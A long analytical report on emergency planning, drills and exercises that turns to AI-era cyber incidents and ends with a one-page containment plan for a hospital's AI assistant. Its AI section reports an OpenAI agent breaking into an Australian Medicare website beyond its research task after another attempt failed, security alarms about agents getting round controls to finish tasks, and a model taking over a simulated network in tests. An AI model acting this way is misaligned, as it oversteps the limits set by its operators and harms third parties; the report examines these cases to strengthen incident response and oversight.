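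The plan also did harm before the spill, because regulators who believed that crews could recover half the oil had less reason to require measures to prevent spills, such as tugs to escort the tankers.

British officials may have relied on a plan that did not exist. In risk assessments from 2008 to 2019, they repeatedly wrote that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The Covid-19 Inquiry asked for the plan but received only two interim ones, which health agencies had written for their own work on SARS and MERS. The Inquiry's chair, Hallett, was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

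Reassurance can be useful. A hospital that alarms its patients about computer failures may discourage some from coming in, and regulators need some document to approve. A poor plan can also be the first draft of a better one. After the Exxon Valdez spill, the oil companies in Prince William Sound began escorting loaded tankers with tugs and paying several hundred local fishing boats to train for a clean-up. Planners can now base their estimates partly on what those crews achieve in drills, although drills in calm water are little guide to how the crews would perform in a winter storm.

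The hospital's six-hour estimate for restoring the patient records could be a fantasy document, and the director may repeat it to the board and the insurer. The planners should write "untested" beside it until they have measured the time in a drill.

### Plans and improvisation

Quarantelli and Russell Dynes, who helped found the Disaster Research Center in 1963, objected to plans that try to control everything. In a 1994 article, Dynes argued that many emergency planners had copied a military model. They expected disasters to cause chaos that only strict command could end. The centre's researchers had found that most people and organisations keep functioning after a disaster, and that new groups form to do whatever nobody else is doing. Dynes wanted planners to help these people cooperate rather than command them.

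On 11 September 2001, ferries, tugs and private boats evacuated several hundred thousand people from lower Manhattan within hours. No agency had a plan for this. Boat crews saw crowds at the water's edge and went to pick them up, and the Coast Guard then called for every available boat. Requiring an official to approve each boat first would have slowed the rescue.

Other events of the same week support the reply that preparation helps people to improvise. The attack also destroyed the city's emergency operations centre, which was in a neighbouring building, and officials set up a new one on a Hudson pier within about three days. They could do this so quickly partly because the city had been preparing the pier for a bioterrorism exercise scheduled for 12 September. The exercise was for a different emergency and did not take place that day, but the preparations gave officials a site and some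 equipment. James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf, who studied the move, thought officials also drew on working relationships built in earlier planning.

Britain's first Covid-19 lockdown shows the danger of going without such preparation. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist, told the inquiry that it was an "ad hoc public health intervention contrived in real time". Officials had not worked out when to impose it, what it should achieve, or how much schooling and income people would lose. The Treasury had not planned for it either because, according to the former chancellor George Osborne, nobody had thought it possible until China did it. Hallett wants officials to compare the likely effects and costs of various measures in advance, so that ministers can choose between them in a crisis. She does not argue that officials should have written a detailed lockdown plan.

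After the pandemic, Sir Christopher Wormald, the health department's most senior official, told the inquiry that "we were overreliant on plans, period." He wanted flexible capabilities that officials could combine to suit whatever disease arrived. This is sensible for testing laboratories, which can look for many different viruses, but it works less well for decisions that someone must make within minutes. If the night manager has to work out her own response from a set of flexible capabilities, she may not finish before the attackers encrypt the network.

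The evidence on both sides is mostly case studies, and researchers tend to write about improvisation when it succeeds. Whether to follow the plan or improvise depends largely on the time available and how closely the event matches the plan. The hospital could therefore keep the card's first three steps fixed, because they are urgent, and add to the later ones: "If a step would endanger a patient, leave it out and write down why." At the next tabletop, the facilitator can have staff practise this by making one of the later steps impossible, for example by announcing that the neighbouring hospital has no room for stroke patients.

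### Drills that do harm

Even a drill that teaches the right lesson can hurt people. More than nine in ten US public schools hold lockdown drills, in which pupils and teachers lock the classroom door, turn off the lights and stay quiet and out of sight. Some schools have also hired actors to play gunmen, used fake blood or fired blanks, sometimes without telling the children it was a drill. In January 2019, during training at a primary school in Monticello, Indiana, sheriff's officers told teachers to face a wall and shot them with plastic pellets, leaving some with welts and bleeding.

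In 2021, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Everytown, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, studied the effects of drills by analysing social-media posts from the communities around 114 schools. Signs of stress and anxiety in the posts were 42% more common in the 90 days after a drill than in the 90 days before it, and signs of depression were 39% more common. Social-media posts are an indirect measure of mental health, however, and adults probably wrote many of them. The researchers did not separate simple lockdown drills from simulated attacks, so their results cannot show whether the simple drills do the same harm.

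Other evidence is more favourable to simple drills. Jaclyn Schildkraut and colleagues surveyed pupils in a New York school district that had introduced standard lockdown drills, and found that they felt better prepared afterwards but less safe at school. Supporters add that the habit of locking classroom doors is worth teaching because attackers have very rarely got through a locked one.

A 2025 US National Academies report on active-shooter drills found very little research on their long-term effects. Its committee advised schools not to simulate attacks or deceive pupils, to announce drills in advance, and to adapt them to children's ages and disabilities. This advice is a good compromise, since a class can practise locking the door and sitting quietly without a simulated attack, and that teaches nearly everything a young child could usefully do.

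Even rare harms from school shooting drills matter because so many children take part. About 50 million pupils attend US public schools. If drills caused lasting distress in one pupil in a thousand, a rate made up for illustration, that would be 50,000 children. School shootings kill a few dozen people in a very bad year, and drills could save only some of them. Planners should therefore look for the least frightening drill that still teaches the skill.

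Drills can also endanger people by teaching the wrong action. Residents of Unosumai practised going to a building that was not a tsunami refuge. In the hospital's drills, the greatest risk is to patients, so the planners should let a ward practise with paper charts during a drug round only if a second nurse is checking the real records. A fake ransom message threatening to publish staff members' own medical files would upset people and teach the night manager nothing, even if it felt realistic.

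### Exercises that are too easy to pass

Simple arithmetic shows how little an organisation learns from an exercise that is almost bound to succeed. Suppose the hospital's planners think there is a 50% chance that their plan would work in a real attack. They hold a demanding exercise, which a good plan would pass nine times in ten and a bad one three times in ten. If the plan passes, the chance that it is good rises to

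(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

Suppose they hold an easy exercise, which a good plan always passes and a bad one passes 95% of the time. A pass raises the chance that the plan is good only from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.475), or about 51%, but the board will probably feel just as reassured as it would after a harder exercise.

Participants sometimes notice that an exercise has failed to identify important gaps. Dausey and Moore (2014), in *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness in Asia, the Middle East, and Africa*, describe 12 tabletop exercises on pandemic influenza that they helped to run between 2006 and 2008, with 558 participants. In each of the six exercises that used rating forms, at least 82% of participants planned to use what they had learned. But in the five groups that were asked whether the exercise had identified important gaps, only 50% to 77% of participants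 agreed. This was generally the lowest score, though participants in Myanmar rated the quality of the information slightly lower.

Dausey and Moore suggest several explanations. Nobody in a tabletop exercise has to carry out a decision. Participants have only a few hours and may disagree about which gaps are important. Some may also have felt unable to criticise their government in front of colleagues. The ratings are a weak measure, since participants cannot rate gaps they all missed.

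The two researchers still recommend exercises as a cheap way to prepare, and they cite reports from some of the countries that joint exercises had improved their response to the 2009 influenza pandemic. One country that had never held such exercises later organised many of its own. Better design can also help a discussion find gaps. *Exploring integrated advice and avian influenza knowledge gaps* (Schreijer, 2026) describes two Dutch tabletop exercises on bird flu, in which medical experts and social scientists first wrote separate advice and then had to agree on a joint version. Working together exposed blind spots in their thinking, especially about closing schools. However, all the participants were experts giving advice, so the exercises could not test whether anyone could carry it out.

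Surprise tests can find faults that discussions miss. In a study described in CIDRAP's *Using fake avian flu patients, researchers show need for faster action*, researchers sent people posing as bird-flu patients to health facilities without warning. Staff asked about symptoms in 93% of cases but about exposure to bird flu in only 10%. A facility that checked only whether its staff asked about symptoms would have missed this problem. Ars Technica (2026) reported that 40% of 73 facilities failed in what appears to be the same study.

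Tests like these may leave staff feeling tricked and less trusting of their managers, and an actor takes up time that a real patient needs. The hospital could at least promise not to record staff names.

### Practices that prevent these failures

Hallett recommends that British governments publish a report within three months of each civil emergency exercise. Within six months, they should also publish an action plan that names the organisation responsible for each step, unless national security prevents it. The government does not seem to be meeting this timetable for Exercise Pegasus. The three main exercise days ended in October 2025, but Westminster Brief's *Exercise Pegasus 2025* records a minister telling the Lords in January 2026 that the report would follow in the winter, after a final phase on recovery planned for the summer. However, officials had already put early findings into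 the new strategy, which matters more than the report's date.

Corrections need owners and deadlines, but a deadline was not enough for the work that followed Cygnus. Somebody also has to notice when a deadline is missed and be able to object. Outsiders can do this if they can see the list, and the UK Government (2025) now publishes updates on each of the inquiry's recommendations. The hospital's board could see its list of corrections every three months. A director who wants to postpone a correction could sign a sentence explaining what might go wrong in the meantime, such as "Until June, nobody knows whether we can restore the patient records." Having to sign it may well prompt her to find the money instead.

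The other failures call for different practices:

| Failure | Practice | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scenario | Try the plan on an emergency it was not written for, and give it an expiry date. | Run the tabletop with a faulty update as the hidden cause. Set up a separate connection for receiving repairs. |
| Lessons ignored | Start each exercise with a fault found in the last one. | Send the porter to the furthest ward again and time him. |
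| Reassuring plan | Give the source and date of every estimate, and mark those nobody has tested. | Write "untested" beside the six-hour restoration time. |
| No room for judgement | Mark which steps are fixed and which staff may change. | Fix steps 1 to 3 of the card, and let the manager adapt the rest. |
| Harmful drill | Use the mildest version that teaches the skill, and ask people afterwards how it affected them. | Practise with invented patients, and never with a threat to real staff. |
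| Easy exercise | Write down beforehand what result would count as failure, and let an outsider judge it. | Ask the neighbouring hospital to time the restoration, with anything over six hours counting as a failure. |

Sir Patrick Vallance told the Covid-19 Inquiry that important plans should carry an expiry date. Hallett recommends that organisers ask a "red team" of outside experts to challenge an exercise before its design is finished. A small hospital cannot afford a red team, but a nurse from another hospital could read the scenario and ask why the attack never happens during an operation.

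## What AI changes in a security incident

The hospital's planners wrote the night manager's card for an attack in which criminals encrypt the network. AI could make such an attack faster, let one person attack many organisations at once, and help the attacker react to what the staff do. It can also find faults in software that thousands of organisations share, or cause an incident that nobody intended.

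Three incidents in 2026 tested responses to some of these changes: a breach of an Australian government website in June, intrusions at South Korean financial firms from late September, and a worldwide rush to repair the programming language PHP in October. None seems to have done the kind of harm the hospital fears, so they are better evidence about delays and decisions than about recovery.

### A breach that nobody noticed

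The delay in any response is the time people take to detect the problem, decide what to do, and do it. Plans for floods and fires can often rely on quick detection, because people see the water or smell the smoke. The hospital's card also relies on quick detection, since it starts when a nurse cannot open a record.

On 19 June an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, learned of the breach only when OpenAI wrote to it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament:

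| Stage | Completed by | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds the breach in its own records | 12 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI tells Services Australia | 10 September | 29 days |
| The news reaches the Prime Minister's office | 19 September | 9 days |

OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 92 days. It found the breach while re-examining billions of past training and test runs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI then planned to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, and that the company now says it should have shared its early findings.

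The Australian side was slow too. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 a.m. in a public inbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon, began testing the claim on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. According to Bot Mutiny, they first asked OpenAI for details a week after that, although the email had offered evidence and a briefing. A phone call on the Friday would probably have saved several days. Auditors had warned of a similar problem in 2024. They found that Services Australia had an incident response plan but no timeline for escalating a response, according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident*.

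The twelve-week delay seems to have done little damage, because OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or kept a way back in. A criminal could have exploited the same access throughout that time.

The usual plan starts when people cannot work, so an intruder who only reads files never triggers it. Planners therefore also need to treat a warning from outside as a trigger, and to have somebody available to receive it at any hour. The hospital could publish a security number that rings in the switchboard room, and give the operator an if-then plan: "If anyone reports a break-in, I will ring them back through their organisation's main number and then wake the technician."

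### Why a phone tree is too slow

Once an attack becomes visible, deciding what to do is often the slowest part of the response. How much this delay matters depends on how fast attackers move.

Official figures mostly cover the time between the discovery of a weakness and the first attacks on it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote in May 2025 that this time had shrunk to days and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* describes a later Australian government advisory that puts the change at "from days to hours". SBS's *'Literally terrifying'* reports that in June 2026 the heads of the security agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States said adversaries were already using AI to move faster.

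The hospital can use those figures to decide how quickly to install updates, but the night manager needs to know how quickly an attack spreads. The best measurements of this come from companies that sell security. CrowdStrike, an American security firm, measures how long criminals take to move from the first computer they enter to others. In its annual reports, the average fell from 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 minutes in 2025, when the fastest took 27 seconds. Many of these attackers may not have used AI, and some attacks were very fast before AI could have helped much. In 2022, researchers at the software company Splunk timed ten kinds of ransomware as each encrypted nearly 100,000 files. The median time was 43 minutes, and the fastest took less than six.

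Suppose the hospital still used a phone tree, in which the night manager rings the technician, who rings the head of IT, who rings the chief executive for permission to disconnect the network. If each call takes 15 minutes, including the time to wake people up, the decision takes 45 minutes.

The planners estimated that disconnecting at once would avoid £20 million of the loss, and that disconnecting after forty minutes would avoid only £2 million. If the saving falls steadily, each minute of delay adds £450,000 to the loss, and disconnecting saves nothing after about 44 minutes. Permission obtained through the phone tree therefore comes just too late to reduce the loss. The table also includes an attack that spreads four times as fast, where each minute of delay adds £1.8 million. Times in the table start from the second ward's report and include one minute to turn off the red switch.

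| Who decides | Delay | Saved in the original attack | Saved in the faster attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, through the phone tree | 46 minutes | nothing | nothing |
| Night manager, after waiting five minutes for the porter | 6 minutes | £17.3 million | £9.2 million |
| Night manager, immediately | 1 minute | £19.6 million | £18.2 million |
| Software | a few seconds | £20 million | £20 million |

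Pre-delegated authority is worth far more than any other change in the table, and it costs almost nothing. Once it is in place, the smaller delays also matter. Waiting for the porter costs about £2 million in the original attack but £9 million in the faster one. Instead of waiting, the manager can guard against a prank caller by ringing the ward back, which takes half a minute. If the line is dead, that is another sign of a network problem.

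### What automatic shutdown costs

Software that monitors the network could disconnect it within seconds, without waiting for a nurse to notice a problem. In the original attack, this would save £2.7 million more than a manager who waits for the porter, and in the faster attack it would save £10.8 million more.

The software would cause more needless shutdowns, which cost £1 million each. The planners expect one attack in fifty years. Over that period, the software could cause two more needless shutdowns than the manager and still be worth having if attacks spread at the original speed, or ten more if they spread four times as fast. The hospital should therefore tolerate more needless shutdowns from an automatic switch as attacks get faster.

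Real software would probably make far more mistakes than that, because a large backup or a software update can look like an attack. One false alarm a month would cause 600 needless shutdowns in fifty years, costing £600 million to save £20 million.

The hospital can still automate the smaller steps. Cutting off one office computer might cost £200 in staff time. At one false alarm a month, that comes to £120,000 over fifty years, which is worth paying if it stops an attack on the first machine. The planners should exempt equipment that keeps patients alive, and the manager needs a way to reverse the software's actions. An attacker who learns about an automatic switch could also trigger it, closing the hospital without encrypting any files.

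More capable software does not remove the problem. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), an electronic intelligence agency, sees benefits in using AI agents for cyber defence, but warned in July that agents that act with little human involvement can cause failures that spread through connected systems. For now the hospital would do best to let software isolate single computers and leave the red switch to the manager.

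### Many victims at once

Emergency plans often assume that somebody nearby will be unaffected and able to help, as when a flooded town borrows pumps from the next county. The hospital's planners already know that an attack could disable their neighbour too, and AI may make that more likely.

The South Korean intrusions took place between late September and early October, according to *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (The Korea Times, 2026). Regulators have confirmed hacking incidents at 16 financial companies, which exposed the personal information of roughly 100,000 people, though more than one attacker may have been involved. CrowdStrike's investigators traced servers used by one attacker and recovered records of that person's sessions with AI tools. In an interview for *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon,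 2026), Adam Meyers, who oversees that team, answered "All of it" when asked what the AI had enabled the attacker to do, and described the attacker as relatively unskilled.

If he is right, the number of skilled criminals no longer limits the number of simultaneous victims. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so it has some incentive to make them sound formidable, but the session records are better evidence than investigators usually have.

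The hospital's agreement with its neighbour is less useful if the same attack can hit both. If each has a 2% chance of an attack in any year and the attacks are independent, the chance that both are attacked in the same year is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. If instead half of the attacks on one hospital also hit the other, the chance is 1%, which is 25 times higher. An agreement with a hospital in another region, which uses different suppliers, would help more than a second agreement nearby.

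Outside experts run short in the same way. Suppose six hospitals in a region lose their computers on the same night, and the only available response firm can help two at a time, for two weeks each. The last two hospitals will wait four weeks for help. A hospital's plan therefore needs to cover weeks without outside help, and its own staff should be able to restore at least the pharmacy and laboratory systems from backups.

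Publishing findings quickly, as CrowdStrike did after the intrusions in South Korea, seems worth copying. It released *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) on 7 October, within days of the last intrusions, so other firms could check whether the same attacker had targeted them. A report on a flood in one town does little for the next town that week, but when one attacker is working through a list of similar companies, early warning may protect the rest.

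### A fault in software that everyone uses

Shared software can also connect otherwise unrelated organisations. PHP runs on about 70% of websites, including many that hospitals might use for booking appointments. In October 2026 its developers repaired two critical faults, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider take control of a web server. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) counts them among a series of flaws discovered with AI.

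Word of the faults leaked before the repair was ready. The developers had scheduled the repair for 14:00 UTC on 21 October (Tsai, *PHP2Shell*, 2026). Attackers made their first attempts on 17 October, and mass activity began soon after the release (Arghire, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, 2026). A security firm that runs decoy servers to attract attackers recorded its first suspicious request about 16 hours before the repair (OffSeq, *PHP2Shell in the wild*, 2026).

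Organisations normally respond to a software fault by installing the update, but for four days there was none, and an organisation that waited for its monthly maintenance would have stayed exposed for longer. Alion (2026), in a Chinese-language article on the faults, reports that British, European and American agencies advised anyone who could not update immediately to consider going offline. The Wikimedia Foundation switched off several systems, which made parts of Wikipedia unavailable to some readers. Websites of the Finnish government, Edinburgh's city council and the Dutch national cyber security centre also went offline. Japanese banks did too, according to *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026).

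Constantin reports that by 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to use the faults, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by 26 October researchers had confirmed some successful attacks but no mass exploitation. On 28 October Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries.

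Irei asked in December whether the security industry had overreacted. This is the preparedness paradox again. Emergency updates and website closures may have prevented attacks, or the faults may have been hard to exploit, as the German cyber agency, the BSI, said.

It is easier to judge whether people decided sensibly with what they knew on 21 October. Suppose closing the hospital's booking page for a day costs £5,000 in extra telephone calls, and a break-in through that page would cost £1 million. By the cost-loss rule, closing the page is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in that day is above 0.5%. Attackers were already trying to break in and the faults were public, so a careful manager could reasonably have put the chance higher. Closing a bank's services could leave customers unable to pay for food, which is a much larger cost, so the bank would need stronger evidence before it closed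 anything.

The hospital's existing plan would not have helped with this decision, because no ward had lost its records and no incident had begun. The planners can fix this by listing each internet-facing system, the software it uses, and who may shut it down as a precaution. The hospital could shut down the booking page at once, but the system that receives blood results from outside laboratories should stay up until somebody has arranged another way to get them.

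Closing the incident is also harder than usual. A hospital that updated on 22 October could still have had an intruder who got in on the 17th. *Your website probably runs PHP. Get it patched today* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Amazon, which had found an attempted attack on the 17th, advised organisations to check for intrusions from that date onward. *After Black October* (Lojo, 2026) likewise told organisations to look for earlier attempts before ending their response. On 23 October the PHP developers warned of a third fault, which affected only unusual configurations and had no fix yet. Organisations should therefore stand down only once they have installed the update and checked for intrusions back to the first known attack.

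### When nobody knows the cause

Most cyber plans assume a deliberate attacker, but nobody at OpenAI had told the agent to break into the Medicare website. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet found in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* that the government had designed and tested its procedures well for malicious activity but not for novel incidents like this one. Officials were unsure whether the incident was novel, so they were late to consider its implications beyond the technical repair.

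Such incidents may become common inside ordinary organisations. A CrowdStrike interviewee told ZDNet Korea (Bang, 2026) that over six months the firm's systems had raised more alarms about AI agents getting round security controls to finish a task than about people. The alarms were not proven breaches, and many may have been harmless. Even so, the fault at ten past three on Sunday could come from the hospital's own software assistant.

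This makes no difference for the first few minutes, because the night manager can check her trigger without knowing the cause, and both switches work whatever the cause is. *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike could not confirm who was behind the South Korean intrusions, but a bank can shut a system down without knowing who attacked it.

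False alarms from AI agents do lower the probability that a trigger means a real attack. Until now, that probability has been one in ten. If the hospital starts using AI agents and they double the number of triggers, it falls to one in twenty, or 5%, which is exactly the point at which using the red switch stops being worthwhile. An agent that has locked two wards out of their records may need stopping too, but switching off its account would do far less harm than disconnecting the whole hospital. The planners could put a switch for the agents beside the other two and have the manager use it first, provided this takes seconds.

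The card's later steps also need changing. If the technician finds that an agent caused the problem, she should keep its activity records, which may be the only account of what it did, and call the company that supplies it. The company may be able to find other customers with the same problem. Australian officials had to wait for OpenAI to tell them, and no rule yet sets a deadline for such reports. In November the government agreed to consider one, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

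### An opponent that adapts

Human criminals already adapt to what defenders do. AI lets them try something else more quickly and cheaply, and an agent may change course without being told to. The agent in the Medicare case had first tried to get unpublished data from another Australian health body. When that failed, it moved on to the Medicare website.

The blue switch, which cuts the hospital's internet connection, shows how attackers can undermine a plan by adapting. The switch works because the attackers are sending commands from outside. If they leave behind software that can carry on without them, cutting the connection might avoid £4 million of the loss instead of £8 million. Using the switch costs £100,000, so the probability of an attack needed to justify it would rise from 1.25% to 2.5%. A report from a single ward means an attack only 1.6% of the time, so the manager should then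 no longer use the switch after one report. The planners should ask their technician every year whether the £8 million figure is still reasonable.

The red switch should work better, because it stops computers from reaching one another whatever the attackers try next. But computers they have already taken over may keep encrypting their own files, so staff might also need to turn those computers off by hand.

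Exercises need more revision than the card does. In the hospital's tabletop exercise, the attackers did the same things whatever the manager decided. The planners could ask an outsider to read the plan, play the attackers and choose each move after hearing the staff's last decision. The outsider might wait until the manager has disconnected the network, then send every ward a message that appears to come from her, saying that the exercise is over. Staff would learn which messages they can trust, and the planners would learn how much of the plan stops working once an opponent has read it.

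### Do the basics cover it?

The main argument against special planning is that most attackers who use AI still rely on weaknesses that organisations already know how to fix. Meyers, whose firm investigated the South Korean intrusions, told Moon that AI had given the attacker the ability, but poor security had let the attack succeed. Several firms were breached through supporting systems for staff or loan brokers, while testers may have checked only the central banking system. The PHP faults were not entirely new either. Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a small group of maintainers had known of the problem for two years.

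Official advice also favours established security measures. The NCSC told British organisations facing the PHP faults to update or consider going offline, according to Heaton. It might have said the same about any serious fault. The Australian advisory tells agencies to fix the basics before they buy advanced AI, and PM&C concluded that the existing fundamentals remain essential.

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had taken over a simulated company network from start to finish in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. But nobody was defending the network, and the institute said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. Developers have released stronger models since then. The result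 suggests that poorly protected organisations are in more danger than before, which is a reason to put basic security measures in place sooner.

The argument is weaker for response. A known weakness still helps attackers until somebody repairs it, and hospitals could not repair a PHP fault that only its maintainers knew about. Attackers who can make many attempts with little effort are also more likely to get past good defences. If a hospital stops 99 attempts in 100, an attacker who makes ten has about a 10% chance of getting through, and one who makes a hundred has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). These figures assume that each attempt is different enough to have its own chance of success. Repeating a failed attempt gains nothing, but AI makes it easier to vary the attempts.

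Ordinary protection lowers the chance that the night manager will ever need her card, and the hospital should spend most of its money there, starting with old computers that nobody updates. But it does not shorten the phone tree. Giving her authority to act, replacing the porter with a telephone call and answering outside warnings at night cost very little by comparison, so the hospital can do both.

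## How companies and banks plan and rehearse for AI incidents

The hospital's planners can get help with these changes. For decades, cybersecurity agencies have advised organisations on how to respond to attacks, and since 2024 several bodies have added advice for AI systems. Banks and AI developers have also begun to rehearse for AI incidents, though they publish little about what they learn.

### The standard process

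Many organisations start from the guidance of NIST, the US standards agency. Its 2012 edition divided incident response into four phases: preparation, detection and analysis, containment and recovery, and a review afterwards. In April 2025 NIST replaced that edition with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). Nelson and colleagues explain that incidents used to be fairly rare and staff usually recovered within a day or two, so a separate team could handle each one and review it at the end. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so they advise staff to pass on lessons as soon as they learn them.

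The new edition sorts the work into six functions. Three of them (govern, identify and protect) are continuous. Managers set policy, staff list the organisation's systems and risks, and technicians install safeguards. The other three (detect, respond and recover) deal with the incident itself. For example, the hospital's night manager turns off the red switch as part of responding, with permission that the chief executive signed as part of governing.

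Nelson and colleagues left out detailed instructions because technology changes too fast for one document to stay current. They expect each organisation to write its own, starting with a policy that defines an incident, sets out how to rank its severity, and lists the roles with authority to disconnect or shut down equipment. They suggest detailed procedures for the most common incidents and for a few urgent tasks, such as rebuilding the system that checks passwords. Supplier contracts should also specify whether the supplier may switch off a service on its own judgement. Written plans, exercises and tested backups are among their highest priorities for incident response.

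### What the AI guidance adds

US officials are still deciding how much AI changes this kind of planning. At a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed dividing AI incidents into two kinds. In one, somebody attacks an AI system, for example by stealing it or corrupting its training data. In the other, an AI system causes harm through misuse or malfunction. NIST plans to update its existing advice for attacks on AI and to write separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction.

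The distinction matters because the older guidance focuses heavily on attacks. CISA's January 2025 *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* defines an incident as something that endangers an AI system, other systems that the AI enables or creates, or the information on them. The Medicare website that OpenAI's agent broke into was none of these, so the break-in fits that definition badly, though it fits Raunak and Cihon's category of misuse and malfunction well.

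CISA's playbook is mainly about voluntarily sharing information on incidents. It gives companies checklists of what to collect and pass on, such as how they noticed the problem, which models and data it affected, and what they have done about it. It also explains what CISA will do with the information. A company that follows the playbook would have a named contact and a partly written report before an incident, which would have been useful to both OpenAI and Services Australia.

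The most detailed advice comes from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose members include Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Under its *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025), an organisation lists every AI model it uses, with its owner, its data and how much depends on it. The organisation then writes a playbook for each type of incident, covering how to detect it, judge its severity, contain it and recover, and what to tell people. The containment steps depend on what the system can do. If it stores past conversations, staff clear its memory. If it looks up documents before answering, they cut off the suspect documents. If it can act by itself, they disable its tools.

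Investigators also need records that ordinary software may not keep. An AI model can give different answers to the same question, so investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure by asking again. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends saving each request, the exact response, the model version, and the documents and tools it used. It wants staff to copy this evidence before they contain the incident, which is good advice when a system gives biased answers but bad advice when it is spreading through a network. In the hospital's original scenario, ten minutes spent copying files would cost £4.5 million. The planners can preserve evidence without delaying containment by continuously saving the assistant's records to a separate machine and disabling its account without wiping anything.

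The framework's table of roles needs similar care. In it, an engineer takes the model offline, the incident commander is accountable for the decision, and staff consult the legal department first. At a hospital that copied this, a night manager would have to find a lawyer before the model could be shut down. The hospital's lawyers should instead give their opinion when the planners write the plan. The document is also becoming dated, as its example of a rogue agent is one that closes a curtain when somebody says "thanks".

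In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works for US intelligence agencies, starts with ordinary failures. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports that In-Q-Tel and a partner analysed 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 and found that 95% involved no attacker. Today's share is probably lower, because the sample ends before criminals had capable AI tools, and because victims often don't report attacks. But an organisation that plans only for attackers would still be unprepared for many failures.

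Brennen's most useful recommendation is that every AI system should have a short-term containment plan before anyone uses it. The plan sets out what to do with a failed system while staff find out why it failed, which can take weeks. Ordinary software raises the same problem, but engineers can usually read the faulty code, whereas nobody can inspect a large model and see why it gave a particular answer. The guidebook also covers who makes decisions, how staff verify and reproduce a reported failure, who keeps the evidence, and when to keep monitoring a misbehaving system instead of stopping it.

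### A one-page plan for the hospital's assistant

Suppose the hospital buys an AI assistant that reads test results, books follow-up tests and beds by itself, and drafts letters to family doctors. One morning it cancels a scan for a patient who needs one, and nobody can tell why.

The planners could give the assistant three settings: normal, drafts only, and off. In drafts only, a member of staff approves each action before it takes effect. Suppose this costs £1,000 a day in staff time, and switching the assistant off costs £3,000 a day. A faulty assistant in normal use would do £50,000 of harm a day, and staff checking its drafts would prevent £40,000 of that. By the cost-loss rule, drafts only is worth using if the chance of a real fault is above 2.5% (£1,000 / £40,000). Switching the assistant off costs another £2,000 and prevents the remaining £10,000 of harm, so it is worth doing if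 that chance is above 20%. One unexplained action therefore justifies drafts only, and a second justifies switching off. Drafts only also lets the technician keep watching the fault while patients are mostly safe from it, although staff who approve hundreds of correct drafts may stop reading them carefully.

**AI assistant: what to do if it goes wrong**

*What it can do:* read test results, change bookings for tests and beds, draft letters. It cannot prescribe.

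*Who is responsible:* the chief nurse, or the head of IT if she is away. At night, the night duty manager.

1. After one wrong or unexplained action, set the assistant to "drafts only". Write down the time and what happened.
2. After a second, or if it has entered any system not listed above, turn off the assistant's switch, next to the blue one. You need no permission.
3. If wards cannot open patient records, turn off the assistant's switch and go straight to the patient-records card.
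4. While it is off, ward clerks book beds by telephone from the printed list, and the laboratory rings the ward with urgent results.
5. Do not delete or reset anything. Its records are on the separate machine in the server room.
6. Ring the supplier's emergency line. Ask whether other customers have the same fault, and ask the supplier to keep its own records.
7. Check everything the assistant has done since the last day staff know it worked properly. Tell the doctor of any patient it may have harmed.
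8. Every morning, the chief nurse decides whether to change the setting, and writes down why.

*Normal use resumes only when* the technician has found the cause, the assistant has passed 60 test cases like the one that failed, and the chief nurse agrees. *If nobody has found the cause after three weeks,* she and the director on call decide whether to keep limiting the assistant to drafts or replace it.

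*Last practised: ______*

There are 60 test cases because, as with the technician's drills, a single test can easily miss an occasional fault. If the assistant makes the mistake once in twenty tries, 60 tests have about a 5% chance of missing it (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05).

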